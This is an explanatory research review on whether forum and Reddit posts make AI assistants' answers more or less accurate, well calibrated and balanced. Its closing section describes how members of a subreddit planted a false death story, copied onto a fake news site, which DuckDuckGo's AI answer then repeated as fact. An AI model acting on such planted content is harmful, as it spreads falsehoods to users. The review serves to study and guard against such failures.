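MMLU is a widely used test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and MMLU Pro is a harder version with ten choices per question. The average also includes two tests not shown in the table.

Compared with no text, Reddit text raised the model's average by 0.7 points and Stack Exchange text by 0.6, while educational text raised it by three. An assistant can read only a limited number of pages, so a forum thread that is better than no text may still take the place of a more useful source.

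As one would expect, Stack Exchange helped most on MMLU's science and maths questions, where it added 2.8 points, more than any other single source except the maths pages. On graduate-level chemistry, its passages lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 21.9%, but that part of the test is small, so the drop amounts to a handful of questions.

The illustrative values above would give a gain of about 20 points for a model with 48% closed-book accuracy. The actual gains were under one point, so Reddit must have supplied usable answers far less than 60% of the time when the model was wrong. This is unsurprising for exam questions, because people use Reddit to ask about practical matters like renting or laptops much more than about subjects like thermodynamics.

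The design may also have led the study to underestimate how much forums can help. Lyu and colleagues deleted paragraphs that closely matched an exam question to keep the test fair, but for an ordinary user, the most useful thread is one in which somebody asked the same question. They also found that removing even the weakest sources from the full archive lowered accuracy, so a source can add more to a mixture than its result on its own suggests.

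### Political claims

In the other experiment, adding forum text made answers less accurate. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. They left out the half-true ones and sorted the rest into true and false. For each claim, they ran a Google search restricted to Reddit and kept up to ten posts. Models then judged the claims with and without posts retrieved from this collection.

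Without posts, eight models judged between 57% (OLMo-1B) and 75% (Claude 3.5) of the claims correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Every model did worse when it retrieved posts. People who judged claims with the same kind of material consistently did better than the models, so the posts didn't completely mislead careful readers.

The models may have lost accuracy because most of them were already more reliable than the posts. The researchers had GPT-4 judge each claim using one post at a time, and recorded whether it reached the right verdict, the wrong verdict or none. Of 16,331 posts, 72.5% led to no verdict. The other 4,497 led to the right verdict 2,685 times, or 60%. Seven of the eight models scored higher than that without any posts. A model that gave the posts as much weight as its own knowledge would therefore tend to lose accuracy, even though helpful posts outnumbered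 misleading ones.

PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online, so the models may have learned some of them in training. That would raise their accuracy without the posts and leave more correct answers that adding posts could make wrong. The average post was also only 161 words long, which leaves little room for replies that correct it. Politicians' claims are a hard test for any source that reflects public argument, and because the test used only Reddit, it can't show whether news articles on the same claims would have done better.

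The results of the two experiments are compatible. Llama got about half of its exam questions wrong, and Reddit contained little about them, so adding Reddit content made little difference in either direction. The models were more accurate on political claims to begin with, and Reddit contained plenty of discussion about those claims.

### Systems built on forum posts

Several research teams have built systems to answer questions from a forum archive. Their results look much better, but they don't measure whether the answers are true.

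*Two-Layer Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (Sudeshna Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to help doctors learn about drugs that users discuss online before much other information is available. It searches Reddit posts about ketamine and xylazine, an animal sedative that has spread through the US opioid supply. It takes the 50 posts that best match a question, summarises them piece by piece with a language model, and combines the summaries into an answer. Twenty-one experts made 76 assessments of its answers to 20 questions. The median score for covering the posts' content was 5 out of 5, and the median rating for invented content was zero.

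Both scores compare the answer with the posts. That works for a question about how users describe a "k-hole", a state that ketamine can cause, because a faithful summary of the posts is the right answer. Another question asked whether naloxone works for a xylazine overdose. A summary could get full marks there by repeating posts that are wrong, which would misinform the doctor reading it. The study also didn't compare these answers with ones GPT-4 gave without the posts, so it can't show whether the posts made its answers more accurate.

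*Enhancing Reliability in Community Question Answering with an Expert-Oriented RAG System* (Aftabi and Farzi, 2026) describes a system that reuses old answers from question-and-answer communities when somebody asks a similar question. The system models users to judge which archived questions match the new one, then merges the experts' answers. Compared with a version that ignores users, it improved ROUGE-1 scores by 3.6% on one dataset and 0.9% on another. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a wrong answer can score highly. For example, "You can cancel without a fee" and "You can't cancel without a fee" share nearly all their words. Human and AI graders also found less invented content with user modelling. Both versions used forum answers, so these results don't show whether retrieving forum answers is better than retrieving none.

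The largest gain comes from chat groups, which resemble forums without votes. *AMAQA* (Bruni, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025) contains 450 questions about 1.1 million messages from 26 public Telegram groups. Accuracy rose from 12% to 61% when a system could narrow its search by details such as date and group, so finding the right message is evidently a large part of the problem.

In this test, an answer is correct if it matches the messages. One question asks whom a group called a "LeBron hater", and the correct answer is Charles Barkley, a former basketball player, whether or not he deserves the label. Bruni and colleagues also removed every question that ChatGPT could answer without the messages. That sets $a$ close to zero, so there were almost no right answers that retrieval could make wrong. Removing those questions makes sense for a test of search methods, but it guarantees that retrieval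 will look beneficial.

### Blocking user-generated sites

Another approach is to block forums for an assistant that already uses them. Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, an open deep-research agent, on all 176 of their questions. They blocked eight domains, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. The mean quality score of the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

The paper's abstract calls this degraded quality, which is a strong term for a drop of 0.04 points. The small drop also isn't evidence that forums contribute nothing to accuracy, because an AI grader scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth rather than accuracy. A fluent report that recommends a closed restaurant could score as well as one that recommends an open one. Zhang and colleagues note that such scores mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes and change little when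 the sources change.

Blocking also removed very little text. Co-STORM retrieved an average of 12.5 pages per question, of which 2.1 were user-generated. Reddit rejects the agent's simple page requests, so the agent usually gets only a snippet of about 25 words from a Reddit thread. If it had read whole threads, blocking them might have removed more useful information or more errors.

The agent didn't search again to replace the blocked pages. It worked with 10.2 pages and wrote reports that were 33 words shorter on average. Any change in quality could therefore come from having fewer sources, whatever their type. Because the block also covered Wikipedia, an improvement from losing bad Reddit advice could have offset the harm from losing good encyclopedia articles.

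### Google's AI Overviews

Consumer products are harder to alter, so researchers have mostly compared the sources of right and wrong answers. The best-known comparison is the one the startup Oumi made for the New York Times. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded their model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

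Facebook was the second most cited source and Reddit the fourth. Accurate Overviews cited Facebook 5% of the time, and inaccurate ones 7%. Neither the Times nor Oumi's account gave the same breakdown for Reddit, the main forum, so the analysis offers no direct evidence about it.

Even the Facebook difference may rest on very few answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the 91% comes from 1,609 Overviews that Oumi could assess, and 137 of those were wrong. If the Facebook figures come from the same answers, 7% of the wrong ones is about ten, while 5%, the rate for accurate answers, would be about seven. A difference of about three answers is too small to show that Facebook makes an Overview less reliable.

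Even a larger sample wouldn't show whether citing social media causes errors. Google may cite social media mostly when it finds nothing better, and those questions are harder to answer from any source. In one example from the Times article, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook page that didn't mention the opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Anyone who counted links would blame Facebook for this error, although the Facebook page can't have supplied the wrong year.

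The links don't reliably show where a claim came from. Of the 1,609 Overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Another 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages didn't support.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's corrected version, which largely answers the first objection. The second is more serious here, because SimpleQA asks for names and dates, and people seldom need a forum for those. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI picked questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rate on ordinary searches could be lower. It also notes that Oumi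 never tested whether users would have done better with the ordinary search results.

### Rating sources by type and topic

Other audits examine whether assistants cite suitable types of source. The largest, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities. An AI judge sorted 761,495 citations by source type and subject, and a grid checked by specialists gave each combination a suitability score. For example, a personal blog counts as suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable sources, and for most models the share was nearly twice as high on subjects such as health and money as on others.

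Blogs and social media together supplied 29% of the citations, and official institutions supplied 17.5%. The forum share is uncertain because many forums block automated visitors, so the researchers had to leave out a large part of the forum pages that the models cited.

The grid is based on the assumption that some kinds of source are worse for a subject, so it can't test whether they lead to worse answers. One example suggests that worse sources don't always lead to worse answers. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, although some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others marketing blogs.

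An assistant can cite a suitable source and still misrepresent what it says. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. Claude Haiku cited unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time, and 12.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. Replacing Reddit links with government links could therefore make an assistant look more reliable without making its answers more accurate.

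Smaller audits show that results depend heavily on the topic. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, although it also had the highest Reddit share in the vendor Profound's figures. An assistant that cites Reddit heavily for shopping advice may use quite different sources to check a claim about vaccines.

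Pregnancy and baby care seem to be another area where forums have limited influence on Google's answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real queries and found that health and wellness websites were the most common sources. The AI Overview was still inconsistent with the featured snippet, a website extract shown on the same page, in 33% of cases. Excluding forums from the results would leave many such inconsistencies.

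### An experiment that would isolate forum content

Apart from the two archive experiments, these studies either didn't grade answers for truth or didn't separate forum pages from everything else that affected the answer. A better test would start with questions for which a current assistant retrieves at least one forum thread. Researchers would save all the pages it retrieved that day, then have the same model answer each question from four different inputs:

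- all the saved pages, including the threads
- the same pages without the threads
- the same pages with each thread replaced by the next-ranked page from another kind of site, cut to the same length
- no pages at all

Comparing the first input with the second would show what the threads add to the other pages. Comparing it with the third would show whether other pages would have been more useful than the threads, without the shortage of text that complicates the Co-STORM test. The threads could easily do well in one comparison and badly in the other, as on the exam questions, where Reddit text did better than no added text but worse than educational text.

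Graders who didn't know which input the model had received would check each answer against independent evidence, such as the company's contract or a clinical guideline. They would need to run any code and also review its security, since insecure code often runs well. The model would also state its confidence in each answer, so the same runs could measure calibration.

The test would have to be large, because the threads would leave most answers unchanged. Suppose they turned 6% of answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, a net gain of two points. Researchers would need about 2,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level. With 176 questions, as in the Co-STORM test, the margin of error would be almost five points either way.

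Studies should also report, for each subject, how often threads improve answers and how often they make them worse. A net effect of zero could mean that threads hardly matter, or that they help with router settings as often as they harm medical answers. An assistant's maker would respond very differently in those two cases.

Choosing the questions may be the hardest part of designing an experiment. Graders can easily check Norvale's cancellation fee because the contract states it. To check which department will waive the fee, they would have to phone the company, probably more than once. Forums are most useful for questions like the second, so an experiment that used only questions with published answers would favor official pages and underestimate what threads contribute.

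## What happens to doubt and disagreement when a thread becomes one answer?

Anyone who reads the whole Norvale thread can see that one customer is sure giving notice is enough, that another paid $180, and that nobody settled the matter. An assistant that summarizes the thread in a paragraph may leave out the second customer, present one person's story as general advice, or state a guess more firmly than the person who made it did.

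The most detailed study of this step is Goyal and colleagues' audit of Reddit Answers, Reddit's own assistant, which retrieves posts and comments from across the site and writes a single answer with quotations and links. The researchers collected a year of posts from ten large subreddits (median 3.5 million subscribers) and ten smaller ones (median 210,000). Reddit Answers refused about three quarters of the posts when they submitted the full text, so they used a language model to condense each post into a short question.

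They asked 10,000 of these questions three times each and downloaded every thread cited in the 30,000 answers. The threads contained 14.68 million comments, so the team could compare the comments that Reddit Answers included with those it left out. They didn't check whether the comments or the answers were true.

### Which comments reach the answer

Reddit Answers strongly favors prominent comments. When Goyal and colleagues ranked the comments in each thread by score, the selected comments had a median percentile of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for the rest. They also estimated that, for comments of the same length, age and position in the thread, an increase of one standard deviation in score percentile multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a comment's chance from 10% to about 24%.

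Reddit Answers also chose early comments and direct replies to the post more often. Direct replies made up 92% of the chosen comments, compared with 53% of all comments. The chosen comments typically appeared 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. The Norvale customer with the $180 bill replied to somebody else's comment a year late, so Reddit Answers would probably have left her reply out.

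Contested comments are rarely selected. Those with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of comments in the threads but only 0.53% of those selected. Comments that Reddit flags as controversial had 26% lower odds of selection than similar comments without the flag. Since scores are a flawed guide to accuracy, some of the missing comments were probably right. But many downvoted comments are abuse or nonsense, and without grades for accuracy, nobody can tell whether leaving them out made the answers better or worse.

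Comments that moderators had pinned or marked as official almost never appeared. Many of these are probably routine reminders of the rules, which an answer doesn't need. But moderators also pin corrections and warnings, and an assistant that skips everything pinned will miss those.

Reddit Answers was also more likely to pick formal comments and less likely to pick comments full of personal experience. Votes and position explained only part of this, about 37% in the case of personal experience. Among top-level comments, hedged and confident ones had similar odds of being picked, although their odds differed when replies were included. Reddit Answers therefore doesn't seem to filter out doubt itself, but it does filter out unpopular comments, which contain much of the disagreement.

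These are correlations, and the score itself may have no effect. A comment that answers the question directly may both earn more votes and suit an answer better.

### The same question, different threads

Reddit Answers often retrieved different posts when asked the same question again. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from the large subreddits and 24.6% of the time for those from the smaller ones.

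Nearly all the variation between answers came from this retrieval step. When two runs on a large-subreddit question had the same sources, their answers were nearly identical 89.6% of the time. When the sources differed, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. The model therefore writes very consistent answers when it receives the same threads, but a user who asks once has no sign that a second search would have found people with different experiences.

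The answers usually stayed similar in meaning even when their sources changed, at least by a numerical measure of text similarity. This is mildly reassuring, but such measures can miss small differences that matter, such as the one between "you'll owe a fee" and "you won't owe a fee".

A typical answer combined posts from about seven subreddits, and only about one in six posts came from the subreddit where somebody first asked the question. Combining posts this way can hide disagreement between communities, for example when an answer merges advice from places with different laws.

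The audit probably overstates how often this happens with national subreddits, because the rewritten questions generally left out the user's nationality. One question from r/auslegal, on how to learn about "my country's law", didn't name the country. The researchers also note that for 79% of sampled questions, no retrieved post matched the question as closely as its source post did. This is weaker evidence of poor retrieval than it sounds, because a question condensed from a post will naturally resemble that post more than any other.

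### From "I paid" to "you may pay"

To see how the wording changes, Goyal and colleagues compared Reddit Answers' responses to 1,000 of the questions with the comments it had quoted. They also analysed the answers that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave to the same questions when required to search. The table gives each kind of word as a percentage of all words.

| | Quoted comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini with search | GPT-5 with search |
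|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 3.3 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Hedging ("maybe", "perhaps") | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Certainty ("always", "never") | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Only the Reddit Answers column shows the effect of rewriting these comments, since the OpenAI models almost never cited Reddit. In that column, first-person words nearly vanished. Some of that is unavoidable, because an assistant that wrote "I paid $180" would be claiming an experience it never had. But it could write "one customer paid $180", which still shows that the claim rests on one person's bill. If it writes "you may have to pay a fee", the reader can't tell whether the claim comes from one customer, forty customers or the contract.

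Hedging words rose by 17% and words of certainty fell by 14%, so Reddit Answers sounds a little more cautious than the people it quotes. This might look like better calibration.

It isn't evidence of one, because calibration depends on which claims the hedges are attached to. Suppose commenters make 100 claims. They state 60 firmly, of which 54 (90%) are true, and hedge 40, of which 20 (50%) are true. If readers take a firm claim as 90% certain and a hedged one as 50% certain, the calibration error is zero. Now suppose an assistant rewrites all 100 claims and hedges 47 of them, about 17% more than before, but distributes the hedges without regard to which claims are doubtful. About 74% of the claims in each group are now true, and the error is

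$$0.53 \times |0.74 - 0.90| + 0.47 \times |0.74 - 0.50| \approx 0.20$$

The rewritten text sounds more careful but is much worse calibrated. An assistant could also move the hedges to the right claims and be better calibrated than the commenters. Word counts can't distinguish these cases, and the audit has no grades that would. Word counts also miss doubt that people express in other ways, as in "I paid nothing, but that was three years ago".

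*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that search reduces hedging. The study put 11,000 real Google queries to GPT-4o-mini, with and without search, and to Google's AI Overviews. Hedging words made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% of its answers with search and 1.0% of the AI Overviews. Words of certainty fell proportionally less, from 1.0% to 0.7% and 0.5%, so the abstract is inexact in saying that confident language was preserved. Only the two GPT-4o-mini figures isolate the effect of search, because AI Overviews use a different model.

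The two results are compatible because Goyal's team compared an answer with the comments it was based on, while Huang's team compared it with what a model writes without retrieved text. Less hedging may be justified when a model has found a source than when it relies on its training alone.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much of each cited page was reflected in the answer. AI Overviews drew on the forum and social media pages they cited about 22 percentage points less than on the average source in the same answer. Short pages also scored low, partly because the method favors long ones, so page length may explain some of the gap. Still, a Reddit link under an AI Overview is weak evidence that the answer reflects the discussion on that page, let alone the disagreement in it.

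### Can readers trace the claims back to comments?

An answer can hedge properly and still attribute to a forum something nobody there wrote. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues broke a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and checked each against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar unused comments from the retrieved threads. They counted a claim as unsupported only if none of the three sets supported it.

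The check used two tools, and their results differed widely. MiniCheck, a model built for comparing claims with sources, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the same claims, flagged 11.0%. Both tools flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on a standard test is 77.4%, so its error rate, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, is about 23%. Many of its rejections could therefore be mistakes, especially where an answer paraphrases heavily or combines several comments. GPT-4o-mini may instead be too lenient. The two tools agreed moderately well on the quoted comments, but barely better than chance on the unused ones.

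The 8.7% figure is the safest to quote, though it isn't a strict minimum, since two tools can make the same mistake. The test also favored Reddit Answers by passing a claim if an unused comment supported it, even though a reader who followed the links might never find that comment. Both tools found the highest share of unsupported claims in finance answers (37.5% and 13.5%), so finance's top ranking is probably more trustworthy than the percentages.

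### How retrieved text changes stated confidence

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured the confidence and correctness of models that retrieved text, but they used Wikipedia, passages written for the tests, or general web search. No published study appears to have measured calibration with forum content.

Kale tested Claude and GPT models and found that search raised accuracy but made stated confidence less reliable. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how search affects a model's confidence in wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in three ways: answering from memory, using a search tool when prompted to, and using the tool after training that rewarded good searches. To keep the comparison fair, they measured confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong.

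On one set of real search questions, the model's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 34.3% with the search tool and to 43.1% after training. Its average confidence in its wrong answers also rose, from 88% to 90% and then 95%, which made its mistakes harder to recognise. Most of the increase in confidence came with the training, so search results alone don't explain it.

A tool for running code had the opposite effect. On a set of mathematics problems, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 91% with the tool and to 89% after training. Xuan's team suggests that the model can take a crash or an odd result as a sign that something is wrong, while search results seldom provide such a sign. If so, an assistant that runs the code it finds on Stack Overflow may be better calibrated than one that only reads it, at least for errors that show up when the code runs.

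In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two extra passages. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, the models still gave one answer with about the same confidence as when there was no conflict, but their calibration became much worse.

The models' confidence rose when the extra passages merely failed to answer the question, even if those passages had nothing to do with the subject. The increase seems to have come from having more text, regardless of its relevance.

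People in forum threads contradict each other and wander off the subject. If models respond to comments as the models in Liu and colleagues' study did to passages, a long thread would make an assistant more confident whether or not the thread contained good evidence, and disagreement among commenters wouldn't reduce that confidence. This is a prediction, and real comments may have a different effect. Liu and colleagues had another model write the misleading passages in fluent prose, but commenters often say openly that they disagree ("this is wrong, I got charged"), which might lower a model's confidence where a contradiction that nobody points out doesn't.

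The calibration of an agent's stated confidence also depends on when researchers ask for it. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents for their confidence after the last search and again after writing the answer. The agents had the same evidence both times, but the first figure was better calibrated. Altering the model's internal state at the first point changed the second figure much more than altering it at the end of the answer. The second figure therefore seems to be largely a repeat of the first rather than a fresh check of what the model has written.

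Training can reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues trained one of their agents, which was right 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.52. In their training, higher confidence increased the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The calibration error fell to 0.18 with no loss of accuracy.

A much simpler correction, which rescales the confidence figures afterwards, achieved an even lower calibration error of 0.15. But the rescaled figures hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 54% of the time after rescaling, close to chance, and 71% of the time after the betting-style training. A user who wants to know which answers to check would be better off with the agent that had the betting-style training, despite its higher calibration error.

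Overconfident figures can still be useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. When agents stated 90 to 94% confidence, even the best one was right only 53% of the time, so a reader who knew this could treat "92%" as about half. Still, answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average.

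Not all the evidence points towards overconfidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Models with search matched the experts' rating 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for models that only reasoned. The gain is large, but the task was to report somebody else's confidence, and search may simply have found the experts' published ratings. The result may not apply to forum threads, which have no expert rating to look up.

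The effect of search may also depend on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped models forecast economics and sports, but often had no effect or made forecasts worse in politics and science. The paper suggests that public web pages are more informative about some subjects than others. The same is presumably true of forums.

Models can also be overconfident without retrieval. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in the same answers when a user proposed them. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it was the model's own. A model might therefore have little confidence in "just give 30 days' notice" as a stranger's forum comment, but more once the same advice is part of its own answer. The study used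 no retrieved text, so this remains untested.

Most of these experiments used small open models, and current assistants may behave better. Kale's results, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are the best reason to expect the problem in larger models too.

### Confident answers to disputed questions

Since assistants seldom give percentages, some researchers have studied their tone. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions, 168 of them about matters of public debate, to nine AI search products and deep-research agents in August 2025. An answer counted as one-sided if it didn't include points both for and against. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if it also had the highest of five ratings for confidence. A language model assigned the ratings, which correlated fairly well (0.72) with those of two human annotators.

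| System | One-sided answers (%) | Overconfident answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1 | 19.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1 | 11.2 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 |

Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the debate questions and nearly always sounded very confident. Its deep-research mode was somewhat more balanced and very rarely overconfident. Longer research seems to have changed the tone much more than the balance.

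These figures don't show how often the systems were confidently wrong, because nobody graded the debate answers for truth. A one-sided answer can be correct if the evidence is one-sided. The wording of the questions also invited one-sided answers. One was why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so a system that listed only reasons why it can't was doing what the user asked. The measure also misses one-sided answers with a milder tone, which is why Copilot never counted as overconfident even though nearly all its answers were one-sided.

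The audit shows that systems with access to many sources often leave out one side of an argument. An assistant that does this when both sides have published articles may well do it when one side is a few low-scoring forum comments. The results can't confirm this, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't report how many of the sources were forum threads.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025), language models summarised 300 contributions to each of several public debates. On every topic and with every model, the summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was 34 times as large as the gap for randomly chosen opinions, but the ratio is this high mainly because the gap for random opinions was almost zero. According to the abstract, the order of the contributions can also bias a summary. This could give the top comments a further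 advantage in a thread sorted by score.

### What readers take to be the majority view

People who read a summary instead of a thread also have to guess what most commenters thought. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of summary with 144 people, who read simulated discussions of political topics. One kind gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the main arguments in prose.

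Seeing the percentages moved people's opinions towards the majority more than reading the comments alone did. In polarised threads, the prose summaries made the discussion seem more balanced than it was, and people changed their minds less.

Assistants mostly write prose, so false balance may be the more common problem. If thirty commenters say that Norvale charges nothing and one reports a bill, "some users paid no fee, while others were charged" makes the thread sound evenly divided. Giving the count would describe the thread more accurately, but it would also encourage the reader to side with the thirty. The reader needs to know that the one commenter had a bill from Norvale and the others may never have been customers, but neither version includes this. Govers and colleagues measured opinions on political questions, where there is often no correct answer, so their experiment doesn't show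 which kind of summary leads to more accurate beliefs.

Other experiments confirm that summaries influence people who could have read further. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw AI summaries on four debated topics. Their attitudes, intentions and the policies they supported were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews in an experiment with 278 people. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews themselves, but often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them.

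Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research study in which users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. So when an answer omits a dissenting comment, almost nobody will find it by following the link.

Summaries may also change what people post. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments in simulated discussions. People who saw an AI summary wrote better comments, but they engaged less with the thread, and their comments were closer to the summary.

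If that happens on real forums, later threads will contain less independent evidence than their length suggests. Under the formula for correlated votes, raising the average correlation between commenters from 0.05 to 0.1 would halve the number of independent opinions that even the longest thread can contain, from twenty to ten. These correlations are only illustrative, because Heseltine and colleagues measured how closely comments resembled the summary, not each other. An assistant that later retrieved such a thread could mistake the influence of an earlier AI summary for independent agreement among forum users.

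## What do live posts add, and what do rumours, jokes and outdated posts cost?

When a broadband network fails, customers notice at once, but the company may take an hour to confirm the fault on its status page. During that hour, an assistant that can read customers' posts has information that no official page contains. The same is true when a software update breaks printers or a price rise appears on bills before the company announces it.

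There seems to be little research on how far ahead of other sources forums usually are, or on how often their first reports are right. One of the clearest measurements comes from Twitter. In 2011, Paul Earle and colleagues at the US Geological Survey described a detector that looked for bursts of tweets containing the word "earthquake". In five months it found 48 earthquakes and gave two false alarms, and about three quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. The agency's catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes for the same period, so the detector found only a few of them, mostly ones that many people had felt. The tweets also couldn't provide an accurate location or magnitude.

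Posts about an outage probably have the same strengths and limits. If 200 Norvale customers report within ten minutes that they are offline, their reports are strong evidence of a fault because each comes from a different connection. But customers can't see from home whether somebody cut a cable, or when the repair will be finished. An assistant could reasonably trust the thread as evidence that the service is down, but not as an explanation of the cause.

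### Same-day news

Fresh posts help only if the assistant finds and understands them. The best evidence on how well assistants handle fresh material comes from news sites rather than forums. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over fourteen days in February 2026. It used 2,100 multiple-choice questions, 150 generated each day from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The questions asked for details such as the host city of a round of peace talks.

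Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. These are high scores for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier, and newer models would probably do better. Without search, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

The models still got 51 to 61% of those questions right without search. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, because each question had five options. If a model picks at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 57% means it could answer about 46% of the questions without guessing. The multiple-choice format also raises scores when search is on. On one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the models had to write their own answers.

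Most mistakes happened because the models did not find the right source. AI judges attributed 39% of the 1,497 errors to a failure to find relevant text, 33% to text on the right topic with different details, and only 3% to misreading the correct source. In one retrieval failure, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%.

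Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. Many of the Hindi failures involved village-level incidents and local administration, which few sites cover. Local forums might fill some of these gaps, but the audit didn't measure what forum posts contributed. If one thread is the only source on an event, an assistant also has nothing to check it against.

### A death that didn't happen

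In late June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short AI answers above the search results, falsely gave June 7 as the date of Donald Trump's death from rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited an invented article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News report about an Ohio man's death from rabies, which didn't mention Trump.

The story began on r/poisonai, a subreddit with about 45,000 members who post absurd claims hoping that AI systems will repeat them. Dozens of their posts mourned Vice President JD Vance as if he had died of rabies, and commenters played along. WKNA49, which looks like the site of a local West Virginia broadcaster, then published an article based on the joke. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) pointed out that the article looked like corroboration.

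Search Assist cited the copy, not r/poisonai itself, so it may never have retrieved a Reddit thread. If so, blocking Reddit would have made no difference, and a count of Reddit citations would miss the case. The r/poisonai posts were planted, but an honest rumour can spread the same way, from a thread to a site that repeats it without checking.

Two other features of the case probably helped the false story get into the answer. DuckDuckGo says Search Assist bases its answers on one or two cited sources, so another source is unlikely to contradict a false one. The company also relies on other firms' models. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which are among their makers' smaller models. It isn't clear which one wrote this answer. DuckDuckGo replied that Search Assist had been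 "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised further updates.

The wording of the question may have mattered as much as the sources. The search in the published screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that he died. A search for those words will favor pages that describe such a death, because news sites don't normally report that someone hasn't died.

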